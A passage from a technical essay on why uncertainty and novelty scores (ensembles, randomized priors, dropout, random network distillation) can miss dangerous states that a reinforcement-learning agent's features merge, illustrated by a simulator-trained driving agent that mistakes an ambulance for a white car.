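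If the agent then drives on a road past a hospital, where 5 per cent of the big white vehicles are ambulances, the true value of p is 0.95, about 49 standard deviations below the estimate. More simulation makes this worse. After 10,000 acceptable outcomes, the standard deviation is about 0.0001, and the true value is about 500 standard deviations away.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that outcomes on the road come from the same process as outcomes in the simulator. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, a series of coin tosses gives a good estimate of the coin's bias, but the estimate is worthless if someone then swaps the coin. They add that most methods assume the model can represent the correct rule, and that measuring uncertainty about this assumption doesn't appear feasible in practice. For the driving agent, the correct rule depends on whether the vehicle is an ambulance,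 and no function of the merged features can express that.

### What the agent met in training

Merged states don't always produce confidence. Their shared score depends on which of them the agent met in training.

| States met in training | What the agent learns | Epistemic uncertainty and novelty | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the safe one (white cars) | Driving on always works | Low for both | Low for both |
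| Both, with different outcomes | Driving on usually works | Low for both, given enough data | Raised for both |
| Neither | Nothing about such vehicles | Possibly high for both | Unreliable |

If the simulator contained no large vehicles, the features of a big white vehicle might lie far from anything in training. A novelty score could then flag both the ambulance and the white car. But the encoder could instead give both of them the features of an ordinary small car.

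When the agent has met both states, it records their conflicting outcomes as noise. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a set of Atari games with added randomness, split the variance that follows an observation into two parts. Writing y for the outcome, o for the observation, a for the action and s for the true state behind o, the split is

Var(y | o, a) = E[Var(y | s, a)] + Var(E[y | s, a]).

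The term E[Var(y | s, a)] is real randomness, which would remain even if the agent knew the state. The term Var(E[y | s, a]) exists only because the observation doesn't identify the state. In the earlier example, driving on has a value of 10 beside a white car and −40 beside an ambulance. If 5 per cent of these vehicles are ambulances, the first term is zero and the second is 0.05 × 0.95 × 50², or about 119. A network that receives only the merged features can learn the total variance but not how much of it comes from each term.

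*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found an example in the game Pong. Its agents predicted a distribution of future reward instead of an average. The exact timing of the reward in Pong depends on internal variables that don't appear on the screen, and over several frames the agent's prediction had two peaks. The Atari simulator is deterministic, so this apparent randomness came from the missing variables.

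In a deterministic world, an engineer can use such noise to find aliasing. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) measures how far each observed reward and next state depart from what the agent's value estimates imply. Without aliasing, these errors would all be zero, so a large variance among them suggests the agent has merged states that behave differently. However, the test needs data from both states, and in a world with real randomness, high variance could come from either randomness or aliasing. The noise estimate may also be too low. Barsainyan and colleagues tested two world models (networks that predict how the environment will respond) and found that they greatly underestimated the variance in games with random events.

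Collecting more data of the same kind won't separate the two states. Suppose the agent starts again from a uniform prior and keeps driving beside 1,000 vehicles near the hospital, with 950 acceptable outcomes. Its estimate of p is then 0.949, with a standard deviation of 0.007. This reflects the average risk accurately, but the agent gets the same estimate beside every big white vehicle. The estimate wouldn't make the agent cautious either, because a risk of about 5 per cent is below the 8 per cent at which it would start pulling over.

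### Absent or under-weighted

The data-processing inequality gives a precise test for whether a difference is absent or under-weighted. Let d_obs, d_φ and d_g be the total variation distances between white cars and ambulances, measured on the observations, the features and the score. Each is computed from the one before, so

d_obs ≥ d_φ ≥ d_g.

If d_φ is zero, the features don't contain the difference, so no choice of g can separate the states. If d_φ is large but d_g is small, the features contain the difference but g under-weights it, so a better score exists.

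A score can severely under-weight a difference that is obvious in the right direction. Suppose the features are 512 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 across white cars, and an ambulance shifts just one of them by 4. A score based on that number alone would have an AUROC of about 0.998. A common general-purpose score is the squared distance from the average of the training features. It averages 512 for white cars, with a standard deviation of 32, and only 16 more for ambulances. Its AUROC is about 0.64 because the other 511 features contribute only variation, which hides most of the signal.

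Li and colleagues measured both kinds of error in image classifiers. They trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, and treated its errors as a sign of indistinguishable features. They then recomputed a standard distance score using only the feature directions that best separated the two sets. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, so the full score had been under-weighting differences that the features contained. The best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing which unfamiliar images to expect. A nonlinear classifier might have separated more of the images, so this method may overstate how much information is absent.

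Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that some kinds of training should be expected to remove information from a network's features. They prove that a classifier trained on a single domain, such as medical images, learns features that contain no information about the domain. The proof treats training as information bottleneck optimisation, in which the network keeps what predicts the label and discards the rest. Ordinary training may not discard as much. Yang and colleagues also analyse partial collapse, which seems closer to what a real encoder would do.

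### Scores with other inputs

Strictly, the equality argument applies only to scores computed from φ. Many detectors can take other inputs. Random network distillation (RND), for example, trains a network to predict the output of a fixed random network and uses the prediction error as a novelty score. RND can take either camera images or the agent's features as input.

| Signal | Input | Can it differ when φ merges the pair? |
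|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities, entropy, estimated value | The agent's outputs | No |
| Disagreement among output layers that share an encoder | Features | No |
| Density, distance or RND on the agent's features | Features | No |
| Disagreement among networks with separate encoders | Observation | Yes, unless all the encoders merge the pair |
| Density or RND on raw images | Observation | Yes, if the difference reaches the sensor |
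| Reward and what happens next | Outcome | Yes, after the agent has acted |

*YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that can hand control to an expert, includes a detector that can take the raw observation, the agent's hidden features, its output distribution, or a combination of these as input. The detector uses Deep SVDD, a method that trains a network to place familiar inputs close to a central point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. This network has its own encoder, and if that encoder merges two different images, they get the same score, even if the agent's encoder would have kept them apart.

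A detector that receives raw input can also give too little weight to an important detail. Trinh and colleagues applied Deep SVDD to a CoinRun agent that ignored the coin. When the detector received the raw screen, the agent did only slightly better than when it asked for help based on its action probabilities. They suggest that the coin covers too few pixels to stand out among changing backgrounds, ground colours and monsters. The agent's own features appeared not to represent the coin at all.

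When safe and dangerous cases have exactly the same input distribution, only outcomes can distinguish them. Sanderink proves that any signal guaranteed to keep working in that situation must use outcomes, and notes that using them does not by itself make a signal reliable. The driving agent gets its first informative outcome after it has failed to pull over.

### Theories in which the agent notices

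Some formal theories of reinforcement learning do cover agents that reach states they didn't know existed. In *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010), the decision maker starts out aware of only some states and can discover others by trying familiar actions. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Zhu, Yang and colleagues present an algorithm that adds each newly reached state to the agent's known set and sets its initial values to the average over the states already known. They prove that the agent's total loss compared with the best policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, at a rate comparable to that of methods for fully known state spaces.

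This result assumes that the agent recognizes a new state when it reaches one. At each step, the algorithm checks whether the current state is in its known set. For the driving agent, that check would compare features, and the ambulance's features are already in the set because white cars have the same ones. The algorithm would therefore use the value it had learned for white cars and never run the step that handles unknown states. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee covers an agent that meets a visibly new kind of vehicle, but not one that mistakes an ambulance for a white car.

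*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) assumes that its agent learns about missing variables from an expert's advice rather than by exploring. This fits the ambulance example better, because a passenger who shouts "ambulance" supplies a distinction that the agent's features don't contain.

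## Ensembles and Bayesian posteriors

Many different settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data, and they may give different answers for inputs the data don't cover. A Bayesian treatment would keep all of these settings and assign each a probability given the data. This distribution is called the posterior, and nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network. As a practical substitute, engineers train several networks, called an ensemble, and treat them as a small sample from the posterior. Disagreement among the networks then suggests that the data don't determine the answer. For the driving agent, this works only if networks that agree about white cars disagree about the ambulance.

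### Disagreement as a score

Suppose that M networks each predict a mean μₘ(x) and a variance σₘ²(x) for the outcome of an input x. As Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, set out, the variance of the combined prediction is

σ²(x) = (1/M) Σ σₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μₘ(x) − μ(x))²,

where μ(x) is the average of the means. The first term is the amount of noise the networks expect on average, and serves as the aleatoric estimate. The second term measures how far apart their means are, and serves as the epistemic estimate. The earlier split of variance over hidden states has the same form, but this one averages over networks. If every network merges the same two states, the epistemic term doesn't register the merger.

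Many value-based agents predict only a mean value for each action, called its Q-value, so their score is just the spread of those Q-values. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) gave a DQN agent several output layers, called heads, each with its own estimate of every action's value. The bootstrap measures uncertainty by refitting a model to random resamples of its data, and in the basic design each head learns from its own resample. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and follows it to the end, so it tries any strategy that at least one head rates highly. With ten heads, it reached human-level scores on Atari games about 30 per cent faster than DQN.

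An agent can treat the same spread as a bonus or a penalty. *Variational Bayes* (2019), a review, describes a method that adds the standard deviation of the Q-values to their mean, which draws the agent towards actions it is unsure about. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the spread as a penalty because its agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try actions it is unsure about. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still relies on the same principle, that the networks give similar values where data are plentiful and different values where data are scarce. A safety monitor would compare the spread with a threshold.

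Other agents learn a model of how the world responds to their actions. With an ensemble of these models, uncertainty is measured by how much their predictions of the next state differ, instead of their estimates of value. *Bootstrapped model learning and error correction for planning with uncertainty* (2020) takes this approach, but notes that the bootstrap alone can't express uncertainty beyond what comes from the observed data. For example, if every drive beside a white car went well, every resample of those drives contains only good outcomes.

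### Randomized priors and dropout

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an extreme case of this problem. If an agent has never received a reward, all the members of a bootstrapped ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. Their remedy is to pair each trainable network fₖ with a second network pₖ, whose random weights never change. The member's prediction is the sum

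fₖ(x) + pₖ(x),

and training adjusts fₖ until the sum fits the data. The sums then agree on the training data. Elsewhere, each depends on its own random pₖ, so they tend to differ. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure draws exact samples from the posterior.

Whether it would help with the ambulance depends on the random networks' input. If they receive the camera image, the ambulance's stripes shift each pₖ by a different random amount, and training in the simulator did not teach fₖ to cancel that shift. Disagreement could rise, although the stripes cover few pixels and a random network may barely respond to them. If both fₖ and pₖ receive the agent's merged features, each sum is the same for the ambulance and the white car, and so is the disagreement.

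Dropout gets a spread of predictions from a single trained network by repeating the prediction with random units switched off. Osband and colleagues prove that duplicating the whole dataset leaves this spread unchanged. An agent that has recorded each drive once gets the same spread as one with a thousand copies of each record. They admit the result is somewhat artificial, but it shows that the dropout rate doesn't adapt to the amount of data, whereas a posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates.

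### Five Q-values that agree

In the earlier four-state example, driving on with a clear road ahead has a value of 10 in the simulator. Suppose five networks estimate the value of driving on beside a white car as 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2. Their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is about 0.14. If each network merges the ambulance with the white car, all five give the same estimates beside an ambulance. The true value there is −40, so the ensemble's mean is wrong by 50, or about 350 standard deviations.

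A cautious decision rule doesn't correct this. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) train agents to maximise the mean Q-value minus a multiple (mostly 4 or 8) of the standard deviation. With a multiple of 8, driving on still scores about 8.9. Even if the networks agreed exactly that pulling over is worth 6, the multiple would have to exceed 28 before the agent pulled over, and at that setting the agent would also pull over for every white car.

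### Why the members agree

The members of an ensemble can agree because the data support their answer or because of what they have in common.

| Method | What differs between members | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped DQN, as tested on Atari | Starting weights of the heads, value targets | Encoder, data, objective |
| Dropout | Which units are off | Trained weights |
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights, order of the data | Data, objective, architecture |
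| Randomized priors | Fixed random networks, starting weights, resampled data | Objective, architecture |

In bootstrapped DQN, all heads share the same convolutional layers, so adding heads can't separate states that those layers merge. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that this sharing reduces diversity between heads. In their main Atari experiments, they also trained every head on the same data because resampling had made little difference to performance.

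Engineers share an encoder mainly to save computation. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that an ensemble of 64 heads on a shared network trained at 88 per cent of the speed of a single network, compared with 11 per cent for 64 separate networks. However, the shared version was unreliable on difficult maze tasks, where the agent had to piece together a route from recordings of undirected movement, and separate networks did much better. This suggests that the separate networks gave more useful uncertainty estimates, although the experiment measured success in the maze, not whether the networks detected errors.

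Separate networks have their own encoders, so they could in principle retain different details of the scene. But in the simulator, none of them earns more reward by retaining an ambulance's markings. Different starting weights may leave traces of the markings in some encoders, but nothing in training strengthens those traces or makes the networks respond to them differently.

Vieira and colleagues trained ensembles of five graph neural networks on eight datasets and found that separately trained networks barely disagree. These networks make predictions about connected items, such as points on a road network, by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring items. When predicting traffic speeds at points without measurements, the ensemble had an average negative log-likelihood of 2.39, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that predicted the same distribution everywhere (lower is better).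 The ensemble had low uncertainty across the whole map, even far from any measurement.

When Vieira and colleagues averaged the members' weights into one network, it generally performed worse than a single member. This suggests that the members made nearly the same predictions with different weights. They argue that the members agree because combining information from neighbours makes predictions vary smoothly across the graph. Every member also fits the training points, so the members have little room to disagree between those points. Vieira and colleagues prove that these two conditions limit how much the members can disagree.

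Ensembles of image classifiers show the problem less. Vieira and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembling image classifiers raised the likelihood of the correct answers by about 20 per cent, while their own graph classifiers gained less than 1 per cent. A driving agent that uses camera images wouldn't have the smoothing that graph networks have. Still, the graph experiments show that training networks separately doesn't guarantee that they will disagree, because the architecture can make them agree where they have no data.

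### Shared value targets

Reinforcement learning has another source of agreement. A value network learns from targets that combine the immediate reward with an estimate of the next state's value. With independent targets, member i trains towards

r + γQᵢ(s′, π(s′)),

where r is the reward, γ is the discount on future reward and s′ is the next state. With a shared target, every member trains towards the same number, usually a cautious combination of all their estimates.

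Suppose three ensemble members value the next state at 8, 10 and 12, the reward is 0 and γ is 0.9. If each member computes its own target, the targets are 7.2, 9 and 10.8, so their disagreement about the next state carries back to the current state. If they instead share a target based on the mean next-state value minus one standard deviation, that target is 0.9 × (10 − 1.63), or about 7.5. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers the value estimate, but because all three members train on the same target, their disagreement no longer carries back to the current state.

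Ghasemipour and colleagues show that shared targets can turn the intended penalty into a bonus. This happened for at least one state and action in 221 of 1,000 randomly generated simulations. In the difficult mazes, agents with shared targets failed completely, while agents with independent targets did better than earlier methods. The two programs differed by two lines of code. But the advantage depends on the task. *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023) notes that shared targets have done better on simulated robot movement, and uses independent targets for the mazes.

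Independent targets wouldn't help the driving agent. Each ensemble member would estimate future reward separately, but they would all learn from a simulator that never penalises continuing to drive beside an emergency vehicle.

### Noise, bias and variance

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that methods such as ensembles can't measure all of a model's epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the true rule is y = f(x) + ε, where ε is noise with variance σ²(x). For a network whose prediction is f̂(x), the expected squared error is

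σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̄(x))² + Var(f̂(x)).

Here f̄(x) is the average prediction over all possible datasets and training runs. The three terms are noise, squared bias and variance. Bias is the error of the average prediction. Disagreement between ensemble members can't reveal it, because disagreement depends on how far the members are from one another, not on how far they are from f(x).

An ensemble also captures only part of the variance. Some variance comes from the particular dataset, and some comes from the training procedure, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the average prediction of m networks trained on the same data has variance

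V_data + V_training / m.

Adding networks reduces the second term and leaves the first unchanged. The members' disagreement likewise reflects only the randomness of training, because they all train on the same data. Training each member on a resample should capture some of the data variance, but Jiménez and colleagues found that bootstrapped ensembles still underestimated the total variance.

Bias also distorts the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the outcomes themselves. A network that predicts this noise learns it from the squared differences between its predictions and the observed outcomes. If its mean prediction is wrong, those differences include its own error, so its noise estimate includes part of that error too.

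Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate both problems with a synthetic regression. They draw x between 0 and 1 from a Beta(1.2, 0.5) distribution, which puts most points on the right, and set

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution of variance x⁴.

To the left of x = 0.4, the curve completes more than seven oscillations with very little noise (standard deviation 0.04 at x = 0.2). To the right, it is smooth but much noisier (standard deviation 0.81 at x = 0.9). A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should therefore be high on the left, where the function is hard to learn.

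Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten networks, each predicting a mean and a variance. Regularisation (the constraints that stop a network from fitting every detail) kept the networks from learning the oscillations on the left, so their predictions there were systematically wrong. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty still stayed low in that region, and the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was far above the true noise. To measure the variance an ensemble ought to capture, they trained networks on 20 fresh datasets, with ten random starts for each. The ensemble matched only the part of this variance that came from training randomness. They found similar underestimates with other methods and on real data.

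Very large networks can represent almost any function, so Huang and colleagues consider the error from a limited choice of models negligible for such networks. Jiménez and colleagues accept that large networks have this capacity, but argue that finite data and regularisation still cause bias. In the synthetic example, a large enough network could represent the oscillating curve, but training didn't find it.

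The driving agent's error is even harder to detect than the one in the synthetic example. In that example, the networks' predictions conflicted with the training points on the left, which at least raised the aleatoric estimate. The simulator contains no ambulances, so the agent's predictions fit its training data and neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic estimate rises.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out data from the same simulator would not contain the ambulance either, so checking the driving agent would require data from real roads or an expert who knows about emergency vehicles.

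### Visible and invisible uncertainty

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of the avoidable error an ensemble reveals. They split the average member's avoidable error into a visible part, which the members' disagreement reveals and pooling their predictions removes, and an invisible part that remains in the pooled prediction. The equivalent for squared error is

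average squared error of the members = variance among the members + squared error of their mean.

For the five Q-values beside an ambulance, this is 2,500.02 = 0.02 + 2,500, where only the 0.02 is visible.

A language model predicts the next piece of text, or token, and its loss is the average negative log-probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. Some of that loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated this minimum and split the rest into visible and invisible parts, using published language models and a family of small models they trained themselves. Both parts fell as power laws in the number of parameters N:

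visible part ∝ N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20;

invisible part ∝ N^(−α), with α between about 0.17 and 0.33.

The invisible part fell faster in every family. For models trained on the web-text collection C4 that differed only in their random seeds, γ was 0.162 and α was 0.240. At those rates, a tenfold increase in model size reduces the visible part by about 31 per cent and the invisible part by about 42 per cent. Larger ensemble members therefore disagree less, but their disagreement reveals a larger share of the remaining error. How quickly this share grows depends on the estimate of the unavoidable loss, which is uncertain.

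The formula for splitting the error also applies to reinforcement learning, but there is little reason to expect the same exponents. A language model can lower its loss by using almost anything in a text that helps predict the next token, so training pushes larger models to use more of it. In the simulator, an ambulance's markings don't help predict reward, so training does not push a larger agent to retain them any more than a smaller one. The agent's invisible error could stay at 2,500 at any size. The power laws also describe averages over many passages, whereas a blind spot may involve a single rare situation.

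Another result from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues bears more directly on ensembles with shared encoders. They trained a model part of the way, then made copies and continued training each on the remaining data in a different order. The later the copies separated, the less they disagreed. A curve fitted to the results predicts that copies separated halfway through training disagree about 63 per cent less than fully independent models. Extrapolating the curve to copies separated with a tenth of training left gives a reduction of about 82 per cent. These copies could still change all of their weights after separating, whereas heads on a shared encoder use the same features throughout training.

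### Larger networks can disagree less

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) found that disagreement also shrinks as image classifiers grow. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and varied the width of their layers. Wider networks were about as accurate but disagreed less, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing and house numbers.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act like an ensemble by averaging over many internal parts. Two large ensembles drawn from the same pool of networks have nearly the same average prediction, so they barely disagree even if the networks inside them do. In support, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network and recovered much of the disagreement of a normal ensemble. Kirsch acknowledges that this doesn't prove internal averaging caused the decline.

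Detection can stay accurate even when disagreement falls. As the digit networks grew wider, their AUROC for telling digits from clothing slightly improved, because the ranking of the scores held up even as the scores shrank. But Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath, who first reported the decline in disagreement, found significantly worse detection in networks trained on small colour photographs. In either case, a fixed alarm threshold could fail, because one that worked for a small ensemble might never trigger an alarm with a larger one.

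Kirsch also speculates that disagreement would vanish in infinitely wide networks, because every starting point would lead to the same function. Ghasemipour and colleagues also analyse infinitely wide networks, but their formula retains the differences between the networks' random starting functions, so the ensemble members can still disagree away from the training data.

### What independent members can detect

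Deep ensembles often perform well despite these limits, and Jain and Bates (2025) offer an explanation in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They measure epistemic uncertainty as the information that knowing the model's true parameters would give about the label. They prove that a bootstrap estimate of this quantity becomes accurate as the dataset grows. They then split the estimate into a part from resampling the data and a part from the randomness of training.

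Jain and Bates tested the split on two datasets of everyday photographs, one of skin-lesion images and one of news articles. On average, the resampling part was 21% to 55% as large as the training part. A deep ensemble's estimate was 83% to 94% as large as the training part and ranked the test cases similarly, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. Jain and Bates agree with Jiménez and colleagues that ensembles capture mainly training randomness, but find that this randomness accounts for most of the variance.

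Their proof assumes that some setting of the model's parameters gives the correct probabilities, which rules out the kind of bias caused by merged features. Their skin-lesion experiment shows how an ensemble can inherit that kind of bias. Each member was a small classifier that used features from the same pretrained image network, so the members could disagree about how to use those features but not about information the shared network had discarded.

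Disagreement can be a good warning when the ensemble members have separate encoders and the new inputs differ from the training data in many ways. Kirsch used 24 classifiers trained on photographs of animals and vehicles to detect photographs of house numbers. Detection worked best when all 24 counted as separate members. Averaging them in groups and comparing only the groups made detection slightly worse, enough to lose the ensemble's advantage over simpler methods. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' language models also disagreed more on chess games, chemical formulas, mathematical proofs and other specialised material than on ordinary web text, sometimes several times as much.

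An ambulance differs from a white car in far fewer ways, so a warning depends on whether at least one encoder retains the difference. Suppose the network that valued driving on at 10.2 still responds to the stripes, and this untrained response lowers its estimate to 4 beside an ambulance. The five values are then 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 4. Their mean is 8.76 and their standard deviation is about 2.4, 17 times as large as before. With a penalty of two standard deviations, driving on scores about 4 beside the ambulance and 9.7 beside a white car, so the agent pulls over only for the ambulance. Standard training leaves it to chance whether any of the five networks responds to the stripes this way, which is one reason to train ensembles to disagree on purpose.

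## Random network distillation

Training an ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one. Random network distillation (RND) needs less computation because it trains only one network, and it scores novelty by that network's error in predicting the outputs of a fixed random network. Burda, Edwards and colleagues designed it in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) to draw agents towards unexplored parts of a game, but a safety monitor can use the same error as a warning.

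### The algorithm

1. Create a target network f with random weights and never train it. It turns an observation x into a list of k numbers.
2. Create a predictor network f̂ whose output has the same length.
3. Let an agent act at random for a short time to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each pixel. From then on, subtract the mean from each pixel, divide by the standard deviation, and clip the result to between −5 and 5.
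4. Let the real agent act, and score each new observation by the squared error ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².
5. Train the predictor by gradient descent to reduce this error on the observations the agent has collected, then return to step 4.

The target's outputs are arbitrary and only give the predictor something to copy. The predictor should copy them well only for inputs like those it trained on. To explore, the agent adds the score to its reward. A monitor would freeze the predictor after training and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

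Burda and colleagues first tested random network distillation (RND) on handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, then measured its error on new images of that other digit. The error fell as the training set included more examples of that digit. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with the RND bonus reached a mean score of 8,152, compared with 2,497 for plain PPO and 4,753 for an average human player.

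The score also rose at many dangerous moments in that game, such as when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. Once the agent had collected the rewards it could reach reliably, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. This supports using RND as a warning, since danger is often rare. But the ambulance, though also dangerous and rare, looks much like something common.

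### Frames or features

Burda and colleagues gave both networks the game screen, not the agent's features φ, so the agent's aliasing doesn't carry over to the score. If both networks received φ, the ambulance and the white car would get the same score whenever the agent merges them, by the equality argument above.

Burda and colleagues shrank each screen image to 84 × 84 grey pixels and gave the RND networks one frame at a time, while the policy received the last four. In a driving task with this setup, a blue lamp could have the same shade of grey as the paint around it. RND would also miss a flashing light that is off in the current frame, while the policy could detect it from the earlier frames, so RND can have blind spots that the agent doesn't share. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) instead gives both RND networks a pair of consecutive states, so the score depends on how the scene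 changed as well as on what it contains.

### Where prediction error comes from

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a network's predictions may be wrong:

- **Too little data.** The predictor has trained on few similar examples. This is the epistemic uncertainty that RND is meant to measure.
- **Randomness.** The thing to predict is partly random, so no amount of training removes the error.
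- **Misspecification.** The input lacks necessary information, or the network can't represent the correct rule.
- **Learning dynamics.** Training fails to find the best predictor that the network could represent.

RND avoids errors from randomness and misspecification because the target is a fixed function of the same input and the predictor can represent it. Burda and colleagues showed why this matters for exploration by testing an agent that received a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so the agent could not predict whether its next step would take it into another room. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, and its final score was 400.

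The same design choice is a drawback for finding blind spots. When the training data include both merged states, persistent errors in predicting outcomes can reveal the aliasing. RND never produces such errors because its target depends only on the input.

### The equivalence with ensembles

Burda and colleagues noticed that RND is closely related to the randomized prior method of Osband and colleagues. If every training label is zero, each trainable network in that method learns to copy its fixed random network with the sign reversed. RND's error can then be used to estimate uncertainty about a function that is zero everywhere.

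Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, made the connection to ensembles exact for infinitely wide networks. In that limit, each weight moves so little during training that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. A function called the neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′), measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output at x. Let ε₀(x) be the gap between predictor and target before training, and let X be the set of training inputs. After training, the gap is

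ε(x) = ε₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ ε₀(X).

Training removes the part of the gap at x that follows from the gaps at the training inputs. This leaves no gap at the training inputs, but most of the original gap remains at points far from all of them, where Θ(x, X) is small.

In an ordinary ensemble of such networks, replacing ε₀ with a member's random starting function in the same formula gives that member's distance from the ensemble's average prediction. The RND gap is the difference between two independent random functions, so its variance is twice that of a single starting function. Half the expected squared RND error therefore equals the ensemble's variance.

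Zanger and colleagues also proved that half the average squared error of an RND model with K outputs has the same probability distribution as the sample variance of a finite ensemble of K + 1 separately trained networks. An RND model with 512 outputs would thus match an ensemble of 513 networks. When they checked the theory with two-layer networks trained on ten points, the two measures differed less as the networks grew wider.

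### What the score leaves out

The formula for ε(x) contains the training inputs but no reward labels. In the ensemble, the labels determine the average prediction but not the variance. Two simulators could produce the same frames but give different rewards for driving on beside a large white vehicle, 10 in one and −40 in the other. If an agent collected the same frames in both, RND would give each frame the same score in both simulators. Reward can affect the score only indirectly, by changing where the agent goes and therefore which frames it collects.

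A low score therefore indicates that the training data contained similar inputs, but not whether the agent's action was right. This is true of RND at any width, because its training never uses the reward. For ensembles, the theorem shows it only in the infinite-width limit. There it is an extreme form of the problem Jiménez and colleagues described, in which disagreement doesn't reveal an error that all members share.

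The proof also assumes that Θ stays constant during training, which rules out feature learning, the process by which an encoder comes to represent an ambulance and a white car the same way. The networks in the theorem keep their random initial features, which usually respond at least a little to an ambulance's markings. Real value networks change their features to predict reward and may stop representing the markings. RND on camera images and an ensemble of trained value networks could therefore give different scores at exactly the inputs where a warning is needed. Zanger and colleagues say it is still unknown how far the equivalence extends to networks that learn features. They also assume a fixed dataset, but an agent's data change as it learns.

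A real RND predictor does learn features, but it learns them to match the target's output. This training doesn't push it to ignore the markings just because they are irrelevant to reward. Whether it ignores them depends on how much they affect that output.

### One lamp among 7,056 pixels

The theory gives a simple estimate of how much a small difference can change the score. Zanger and colleagues designed a variant of RND whose error has the variance of an exact Bayesian posterior,

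Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x).

Ordinary RND has a variance of the same form if the kernel that describes its random starting functions is proportional to Θ. Suppose there is only one training input, and scale the kernel so that every input has similarity 1 to itself. If a new input has similarity ρ to the training input, the share of the original variance that remains is

1 − ρ².

| Similarity ρ | Share of the initial expected error that remains |
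|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% |
| 0.999 | 0.2% |

Adding more training inputs can only reduce this share, so 1 − ρ² for the most similar training input is an upper limit.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the similarity ρ of two frames is the fraction of their pixels that match. A lit lamp covering 7 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 × 84 frame gives ρ ≈ 0.999, so at most 0.2 per cent of the initial error remains. A giraffe that fills a quarter of the frame gives ρ = 0.75 and leaves up to 44 per cent, about 220 times as much. The score depends on how much of the picture has changed, regardless of how important the lamp is for choosing the right action.

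Ordinary variation makes the lamp even harder to detect. If a new white car differs from its closest training frame in 5 per cent of the pixels, the formula gives 9.75 per cent. Switching on a lamp in the same frame raises this to 9.94 per cent. Chance variation between frames can easily be larger. According to the distribution that Zanger and colleagues derived, a score with 512 outputs has a standard deviation of about 6 per cent of its mean from the random choice of weights alone. The lamp is present in the input and does raise the score, but it is under-weighted.

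The lamp could still stand out if the training data covered ordinary variation so densely that new white cars scored far below 0.2 per cent. The scaling in step 3 of the algorithm may also help when the camera is fixed. A pixel that has hardly changed during training has a tiny standard deviation, so a lamp lighting up there produces a value near the limit of 5. The scaling no longer helps when the camera is on a moving car, because nearly every pixel varies all the time.

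### Small changes in real games

Finite networks show a similar weakness. *Self-supervised network distillation* (Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš, 2023) found that RND detects large changes in a game, but small ones are "almost invisible" to it. The paper attributes this to the random target. In Montezuma's Revenge, the target's outputs clearly separated rooms but were close together for states within a room, which made them easy for the predictor to copy.

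To fix this, they trained the target as well. In one of three versions, the target learns to give nearly equal outputs for two noisy copies of the same frame, and outputs that are a set distance apart for two different frames. None of the versions uses reward to train the target.

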